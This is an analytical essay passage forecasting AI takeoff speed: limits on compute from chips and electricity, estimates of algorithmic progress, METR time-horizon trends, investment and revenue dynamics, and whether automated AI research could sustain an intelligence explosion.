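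Growth since then has been faster than they predicted. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. It is now expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would almost certainly need more power than that. TSMC's latest factory in Tainan is due to start production less than two years after the company announced it, not four or five.

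The Tainan factory is probably quick because TSMC is copying a process it already knows, in a place where it already has factories. A new generation of chips still takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production. Suppliers can also start work before a lab places its order. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying that cloud companies began arranging electricity for their current data centres five or six years ago. A lab that rents from one of these companies waits much less time than the table suggests.

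The evidence so far therefore suggests that each tenfold increase adds closer to four months than a year. But the longest delays in the table begin at $300 billion invested in compute, which no lab has yet reached.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. It estimated how large a run each physical limit would allow:

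| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data estimate starts from the roughly 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web and adds images, video and audio. Latency limits training because a model must process its data in sequence, each step takes some minimum time, and processing more data per step eventually stops helping. Neither data nor latency looked likely to limit training before power or chips did.

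Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by 2030 and lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and the run could last three times as long. It would then need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, of which one company might use 26%, or 8 gigawatts, for a single run.

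The power forecast has held up fairly well. It implied that US capacity for AI would grow 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated US capacity at 5 gigawatts, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts world capacity at over 10 gigawatts. Single sites are ahead of the forecast. The largest known site had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, and the record has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a site would reach 5 gigawatts, the top of the range forecast for 2030, in the spring of 2028.

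The chip forecast now looks cautious. Its central estimate was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. If a run can take 26% of the world's AI chips, that requires a world total of about 385 million. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. The total would pass 385 million in early 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and by the end of 2030 if it grew 1.8-fold a year. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run needs to grow about 40-fold from its probable size in December 2026, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would be just enough. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again judged continued scaling feasible, but named shortages of chips and energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

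Epoch AI also expected power to become a constraint before chip production did. So far chips have been scarcer. Wei's customers told him around the start of 2026 that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck. In October he reported that TSMC's staff had checked the construction and power supply of American data centres and found the cloud companies well prepared. TSMC isn't neutral, since it supplies the chips, but it has good reason to check because it would suffer if its customers couldn't plug them in.

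### Electricity and grid connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is less optimistic. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reports that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects companies won't build all of them.

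AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or 386 terawatt-hours a year. That is equivalent to a continuous 44 gigawatts. Added to the 10 gigawatts of 2025, it implies roughly 54 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, or about 73 if the new facilities use only 70% of their capacity on average.

AI's demand for power would pass the IEA's figure for 2030 between mid-2028 and early 2029 if computing power kept growing at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year. Computing power per watt has been improving by 1.28- to 1.43-fold a year. The lower figure is Epoch AI's long-run trend, and the higher one follows from the largest sites, where computing power doubles every seven months and electrical capacity every ten. With a middle value of 1.35, demand for power would grow 1.9-fold a year, from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 37 at the end of 2027 and 71 a year later.

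Developers could add more power than the IEA projects. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could build gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. Companies that will pay $30,000 for a chip can afford expensive electricity. But the owner of a plant due to open in 2029 has to commit to it by 2026, without being sure that anyone will need the power.

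### Which limit comes first?

Chip supply now limits how fast compute can be added, and memory will probably be its tightest part until the end of 2027. Packaging and 3-nanometre logic are nearly as tight. Data centre delays already affect some companies, including Microsoft, whose outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but they don't yet limit the industry as a whole.

Power is likely to become as important a limit as chip supply in about 2028, when new chip factories open and AI's demand for electricity approaches the IEA's projection for 2030. By about 2029, AI will also be running out of manufacturing capacity to take from other chips. If AI spending keeps growing at its current pace, it will pass 2% of world output in late 2028, so the physical and financial limits may well take effect at about the same time.

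The limits on power and wafers imply similar growth afterwards. If AI's power supply follows the IEA's path to 2030, computing power grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.0 a year on average. If wafers are the limit, the factor is 1.7 to 2.0. Both rates are well below today's 2.5 but well above the 1.4 in *Slowdown After 2028*, which assumes that only price-performance keeps improving.

The physical compute in the largest training run now grows by about 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. That rate would fall to between 0.23 and 0.30 once runs stop getting longer and stop taking a larger share of the world's chips, and AI chips stop displacing other chips. If better algorithms kept adding 0.45 OOMs a year, growth in effective compute would slow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, from 1.15 OOMs a year to about 0.7.

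## Does algorithmic progress slow when compute growth slows?

That factor of 1.5 to 1.7 depends on algorithms improving just as fast when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, saturation has about twice the effect.

Suppose the physical compute in the largest training run grows by 0.65 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.20 afterwards, and algorithms add 0.50 OOMs a year before saturation. Effective compute then grows by 1.15 OOMs a year before saturation. If algorithms still add 0.50 afterwards, growth falls to 0.70, slowing by a factor of 1.6. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, algorithms add only 0.15 and growth falls to 0.35, slowing by a factor of about 3.3. A three-OOM gap that takes 2.6 years to cross before saturation takes 4.3 years after it in the first case and 8.5 in the second. In Davidson's toy model, growth slows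 by a factor of at most 1.75, which is much closer to the first case.

If algorithmic progress continues at its current rate after spending saturates, that rate affects how much the growth of effective compute slows. Growth slows by a factor of 1.4 if algorithms add 1.0 OOM a year, and by 1.9 if they add 0.3. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, the factor is 3.3 regardless of the initial rate.

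### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from lists of models with known release dates, training compute and test scores. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. After updating the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly gain.

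Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale so that they could compare models that had never been given the same test. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithms, and estimated algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to measure the effect of compute. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1.

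The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) and reach the same scores with far less compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without producing new ones, so it does little to shorten takeoff.

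| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Interval | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 0.48 |
| Capability across 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 0.78 |
| Length of software tasks that AI can do | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 0.55 |
| All training, Epoch AI's best guess in early 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 1.0 |
| Cheapest model to reach a given level | 60-fold | – | 1.76 |

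Several other figures are also near threefold or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things. One of them is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of achieving a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Algorithmic progress accounts for about threefold of that, but this is a reduction in the cost of running models, not training them.

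The 0.50 in the illustration is near the low end of the estimates, and the true figure could easily be twice as high. None of these estimates shows how fast algorithms would have improved if compute had grown more slowly, because compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

Some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. In experiments on small models of at most 29 million parameters, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving.

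A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress if developers keep training larger models. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's projections to estimate how much algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, so a little over half of the measured progress, counted in doublings, would have remained without larger runs. Almost all of that half comes from the switch to the Transformer.

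These projections extend the experiments by about five orders of magnitude, so the exact split is doubtful. But an experiment with a different design also found slow progress at a fixed scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of a published training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year (0.20 OOMs a year).

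Patel and Han give good reasons why progress at the frontier is faster than they measured. They left out synthetic data, their tests were easy, and many inventions help only in large runs. They think better model designs helped mainly by preventing failures that occur only in large runs, which made those runs possible. If so, much of that research would be worth less once runs stopped growing.

The best evidence that algorithmic progress does not slow with compute growth is recent. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet GPT-5 was a much better model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than inventions that depend on scale. Still, OpenAI's total R&D compute grew about 2.4-fold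 in 2025, so these gains came while the compute available for experiments was growing.

Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Forethought expects these gains to depend on scale too, since a weak model rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. Nobody has measured how much they depend on it.

Forethought also describes how dependence on scale could make algorithmic progress faster than we would expect from the past. If each new scale makes new kinds of algorithm possible, researchers may still have plenty to discover at 10²⁷ FLOP when compute stops growing quickly. Results at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to progress at 10²⁷.

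### Why experiments might set the pace

Slower compute growth could also mean that researchers find fewer new algorithms, because they need compute to test ideas and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A review of past advances, described by its co-author in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones. Edelman and Ho, who forecast longer lead times, expect slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments.

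*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turned this idea into a model. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In April 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

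The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI usually finishes tasks several times faster than people do, and that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do any job for a day. METR's test tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

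Whitfill and colleagues' model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency, A, times training compute, C:

> Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve, using a standard equation from the economics of innovation. E is the compute that a lab uses for experiments:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1–β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find further improvements. Both are positive. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g(A):

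> g(A) ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, and past progress lowers it, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. The rate is steady only when the two effects cancel, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A). Rearranging gives the steady state:

> g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If algorithms improve faster than the steady rate, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows back to that rate, and if they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. So to keep algorithms improving by a constant percentage each year, a lab must also increase its experiments by a constant percentage each year. With a fixed budget for experiments, algorithms would still improve, but the percentage gain would shrink each year.

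The last step connects this to the time horizon. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at ε × (g(C) + g(A)). If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total, so:

> g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R&D compute)

Horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that implies ε was constant too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

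If ε stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The fall in compute growth from 0.65 to 0.20 OOMs a year in the illustration would then lengthen the horizon doubling time from seven months to 23.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If ε is constant, a log-log plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models that share the same algorithms, and its slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family's developers trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way.

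The analysis used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. The horizons for some of the Llama results came from METR's tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes, and the rest came from scores on other tests. After allowing for differences in level between model families and tests, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data. The ratio of data to model size therefore varied, and this ratio affects how efficiently training uses compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some levelling off remained.

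A curve that bends downward fits a little better still, with an R² of 0.972. If it's right, each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller multiple, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay one-week horizons by seven years instead of two.

The test supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude in compute, though it covers only two families of models. It provides no evidence for the second equation, the one that matters here. Every model in a family has the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show what makes algorithms improve.

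The historical trends don't settle the question either, because the two theories' predictions differ only when compute growth changes. If algorithms had improved threefold every year regardless of how many experiments labs ran, steady compute growth would still have produced steady growth in horizons.

### The forecast, and horizons measured since

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would grow after 2030 as fast as in the last year of the projection. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

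In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon about seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth has slowed. A higher training requirement lengthens takeoff for the same reason.

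Horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates from METR's revised data of January 2026 that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their broader measure, which rose by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 points a year afterward.

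Compute growth does not easily explain this speed-up. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to go from growing fivefold a year to more than twentyfold. Neither training compute nor OpenAI's R&D compute showed such an increase. So the two were not proportional in the first period when horizon growth clearly changed.

Part of the rule may still hold, because labs were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a very low level, so its compute grew far faster than total compute. Reinforcement learning's share of compute can't rise forever, just as the largest run's share of the world's chips can't. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a large part of compute spending.

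That slowdown isn't yet visible. In November 2026, METR's researchers still found rapid improvement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI that does research, an input that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out.

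Flaws in the time horizon measure don't explain the speed-up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, even though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. But o3's horizon was already well past 30 minutes in April 2025, so the easy progress below 30 minutes can't explain the rapid growth since then.

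The more serious limitation is that the tasks leave out work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore overstate progress toward full automation.

Epoch AI's latest figures for the labs' compute spending show that the slowdown hasn't begun, so the faster trend doesn't refute the forecast. But the trend does change which milestones a slowdown would delay. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were near that level. A working month is about ten times as long, so if horizons kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach a month in 2027, before the projected slowdown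 could delay them.

### Experiments or researchers?

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out researchers because they think it plausible that compute is the real bottleneck. In an extension, they replace experiments in the second equation with a mixture of experiments and researchers, L:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1–β) × (E^(1–α) × L^α)^λ

The steady state becomes:

> g(A) = (λ/β) × [(1 – α) × g(E) + α × g(L)]

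Whitfill and colleagues take α to be 0.67 and λ/β to be 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill's earlier analysis of OpenAI, whose staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With these figures, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, not 50%, so they conclude that adding researchers makes little difference.

Counting researchers as well as experiments makes more difference when compute growth falls further, and in the illustration it falls by more than two thirds. An α of 0.67 gives researchers twice the weight of experiments, which fits poorly with the assumption that only experiments matter. Staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, or 0.20 OOMs, so the combined research input grows by 0.33 × 0.65 + 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.35 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.20 after it. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to this input, it adds 0.29 OOMs a year after saturation, nearly twice as much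 as if only experiments counted.

The next table adds this case and one based on Forethought's split to the two extremes. In the Forethought case, 54% of algorithmic progress continues regardless of compute growth, and the rest slows by the same proportion as compute growth.

| What happens to algorithms after saturation | OOMs per year from algorithms | OOMs per year of effective compute | Slowdown factor | Years to cross three OOMs |
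|---|---|---|---|---|
| They improve as fast as before | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| The part that needs larger runs slows | 0.34 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| They depend on experiments and researchers | 0.29 | 0.49 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 8.5 |

The middle rows look more realistic than either extreme. Algorithms have improved even at a fixed scale, and capabilities improved faster in 2024 without a matching jump in compute, so it is probably too pessimistic to assume that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. But so many inventions depend on large runs or large experiments that algorithmic progress would probably slow at least somewhat if compute growth fell by two thirds.

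The middle rows could overstate or understate the slowdown. If both effects operate, the slowdown is sharper than either row shows. In the third row, labs keep hiring as fast as before, although the same investors pay for staff and chips. If hiring slows as much as compute, algorithmic progress again slows in full proportion. In the equation, extra researchers can also make up for missing experiments, which may not work if every idea needs a large test run. The values of α and λ/β are uncertain too, and Ho and Whitfill warned that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

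Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because it lasts only months while compute is growing quickly. But progress returns to its steady rate at a speed that depends on λ × g(E), so the delay lengthens when compute growth falls. If λ is 1 and algorithmic progress eventually slows in full proportion to compute growth, its contribution in the illustration falls from 0.50 OOMs a year to 0.27 after one year, 0.21 after two, and eventually 0.15.

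If takeoff begins at saturation, this delay would shorten the time developers need to cross a three-OOM gap from 8.5 years to 7.4, or to 6.6 if λ is 0.5. If takeoff begins many years later, the delay would have almost no effect, and crossing the gap would still take about 8.5 years.

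## Could AI revenue and automated research keep growth from slowing?

The estimates so far assume that investors pay for AI and people improve it. But AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work would generate a lot of revenue, which could fund more chips. It could also do much of the AI research. Effective compute might then grow faster as full automation approaches, even if spending had saturated years before.

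### Waking up to the value of automation

Davidson assumes that investors, companies and governments will "wake up" to how much automation is worth, and then invest as quickly as they can. The *Takeoff speeds report* supports this with a rough calculation. If AI takes over 20% of tasks, people can concentrate on the other 80%, so each of those tasks gets 25% more workers. World output could then rise by up to 25%, or about $20 trillion a year when Davidson wrote. The gain might be half as large because some work isn't cognitive, but even that was 500 times what the world was spending on AI chips. Davidson expects the wake-up to come, at the latest, when AI produces tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably earlier, when impressive demonstrations make the potential obvious.

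Research budgets also rise after the wake-up. Davidson guesses that spending on hardware research would grow 17% a year instead of 5%, which could eventually raise the growth of FLOP per dollar from 25% a year to as much as 88%. That would add 0.27 OOMs a year, nearly as much as the largest run's rising share of chips adds in the toy model. But the speedup would take many years, so little of it would happen during a short takeoff.

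Investors have already partly recognized AI's potential. World spending on AI chips in 2025 was about ten times Davidson's figure of $20 billion, and revenue is growing even faster than spending. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by about 48% in the third quarter, or 4.8-fold a year, so growth has returned to roughly the 2025 rate.

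Even this slower growth might be enough to pay for the build-out. The two labs earn $108 billion a year, and the five largest builders need about $490 billion a year to earn a 10% return on what they have invested since 2022. If the required income grows 70% a year, the labs' revenue would match it in a year and a half by growing 4.8-fold a year, or in 2.7 years by growing threefold a year. The comparison is rough, since the labs have other costs and the builders have other customers. But it suggests that revenue could raise the limit on spending above 1% or 2% of world output at about the time spending reaches it.

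Revenue can make the slowdown milder but can't prevent it, because chip factories take years to build. However much customers paid, growth in the physical compute of the largest training run would fall from 0.70 OOMs a year to between 0.23 and 0.30. Without enough revenue, it might fall to the 0.17 that comes from better chips.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

The economic model *GATE* implies that the optimal investment in AI today is about $25 trillion, given assumptions about how much compute automation needs and what automation would be worth. That is a fifth of world output and 30 times what the five largest builders expect to invest in 2026.

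Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, which built the model, call this result dubious because they expect investors to scale up in steps. They also note that *GATE* doesn't explicitly represent the years it takes to build data centres and chip factories. Nobody could spend $25 trillion on AI this year, because that is more than 100 times the value of all AI chips sold in 2025.

The figure is still a useful measure of how much investors might be holding back. If automation is worth anywhere near as much as *GATE* assumes, investment is far below the level that would pay off, and convincing evidence of that could make it rise sharply.

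### Why a late jump would make takeoff fast

Suppose disappointing revenue holds AI spending at 1% of world output for several years, while chips and algorithms improve slowly. Then AI reaches partial automation, and investors become willing to spend 10%. The tenfold increase in spending adds one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, which an earlier boom would already have added. At Davidson's post-saturation speed of 0.4 OOMs a year, a three-OOM gap takes 7.5 years to cross. If higher spending covers one of those OOMs, the other two take five years at the slow speed, plus the time it takes spending to rise.

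A slow period before takeoff therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed depends on whether spending stopped growing because it had reached its true limit or because investors underestimated AI.

The jump would be hard to make with new chips, because at Davidson's continuous growth rate of 22% a year, the number of chips takes about ten years to grow tenfold. A quick jump would require moving chips from other uses, as when one buyer takes most of Nvidia's output for a year. But by then many of those chips would be running AI that does a fifth of the world's cognitive work, and moving them to training would mean giving up some of the revenue that caused the wake-up. I therefore expect a late jump to add less than a full order of magnitude, unless a government insisted on it.

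### When automation outweighs investment

AI can also replace the people who do research. Davidson estimates that once AI can do about 25% of tasks, automation contributes more to software and hardware research than rising human investment does. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%.

A simplified version of the earlier calculation shows why automation eventually dominates. If people move to the tasks that AI can't do, then:

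> effective researchers = researchers ÷ (1 – share of tasks automated)

Automating 25% of tasks makes the workforce 1.33 times as effective, and automating 90% makes it ten times as effective, not counting any advantage AI has over people at those tasks. Raising the share from 20% to 30% increases the workforce's effectiveness by only 14%, but raising it from 80% to 90% doubles it. So if automation advances at a steady pace, its contribution to growth keeps rising. Davidson expects human spending on software research to grow by only about 28% a year.

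The threshold for chip spending is presumably higher because cognitive labour can't replace factories. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same.

AI research may already have reached the 25% threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. However, Anthropic was measuring its own work, and Davidson's thresholds refer to tasks weighted by pay. Epoch AI has listed over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Repeating those ratings over time would give a more independent measure.

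### Can software progress sustain itself?

If AI did all the research, software might improve faster and faster even on a fixed number of chips, because more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which counteracts this acceleration.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress shows which effect wins. Research effort raises progress with an exponent of λ, and past progress slows it with an exponent of β. If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A:

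> g(A) ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ–β)

Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. When λ is 1, this means that each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles efficiency. Eth and Davidson (2025) call r the returns to software R&D in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

| Returns, r | Efficiency gain from doubling cumulative research | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before |
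|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9-fold | 4% longer |
| 1.0 | 2-fold | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 3.7-fold | 28% shorter |

Estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated.

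The figure of 0.95 comes from Ho and Whitfill's analysis of OpenAI and covers both experiments and researchers. On fixed hardware, only the number of AI researchers can grow. If researchers have two thirds of the weight, as in Whitfill and colleagues' extended model, the relevant figure is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and progress would fade.

Whether automated research can keep growth from slowing depends largely on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. In the first, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In the second, which accounts for the increasing size of the experiments needed to test ideas at the frontier, they are strong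 complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing unless compute grows as well.

Chan and colleagues consider the question open, because researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from very small ones and might get better at it. Evidence that many inventions help only at large scale makes the second model hard to dismiss, but probably not every useful experiment has to grow as fast as the largest run.

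*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds another condition. Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers, and it lets them take over tasks that only people could do before. In the paper's model, the weaker of these two effects determines whether progress accelerates. A million more AI researchers would add little if they all had to wait for a few people to choose the next experiment.

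### How much AI speeds up AI research now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

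The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

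To double the pace of AI progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Researchers' work is also only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

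Cotra guesses about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. For the new pace to continue, this multiple must keep rising, and it would have to rise faster if compute growth slowed.

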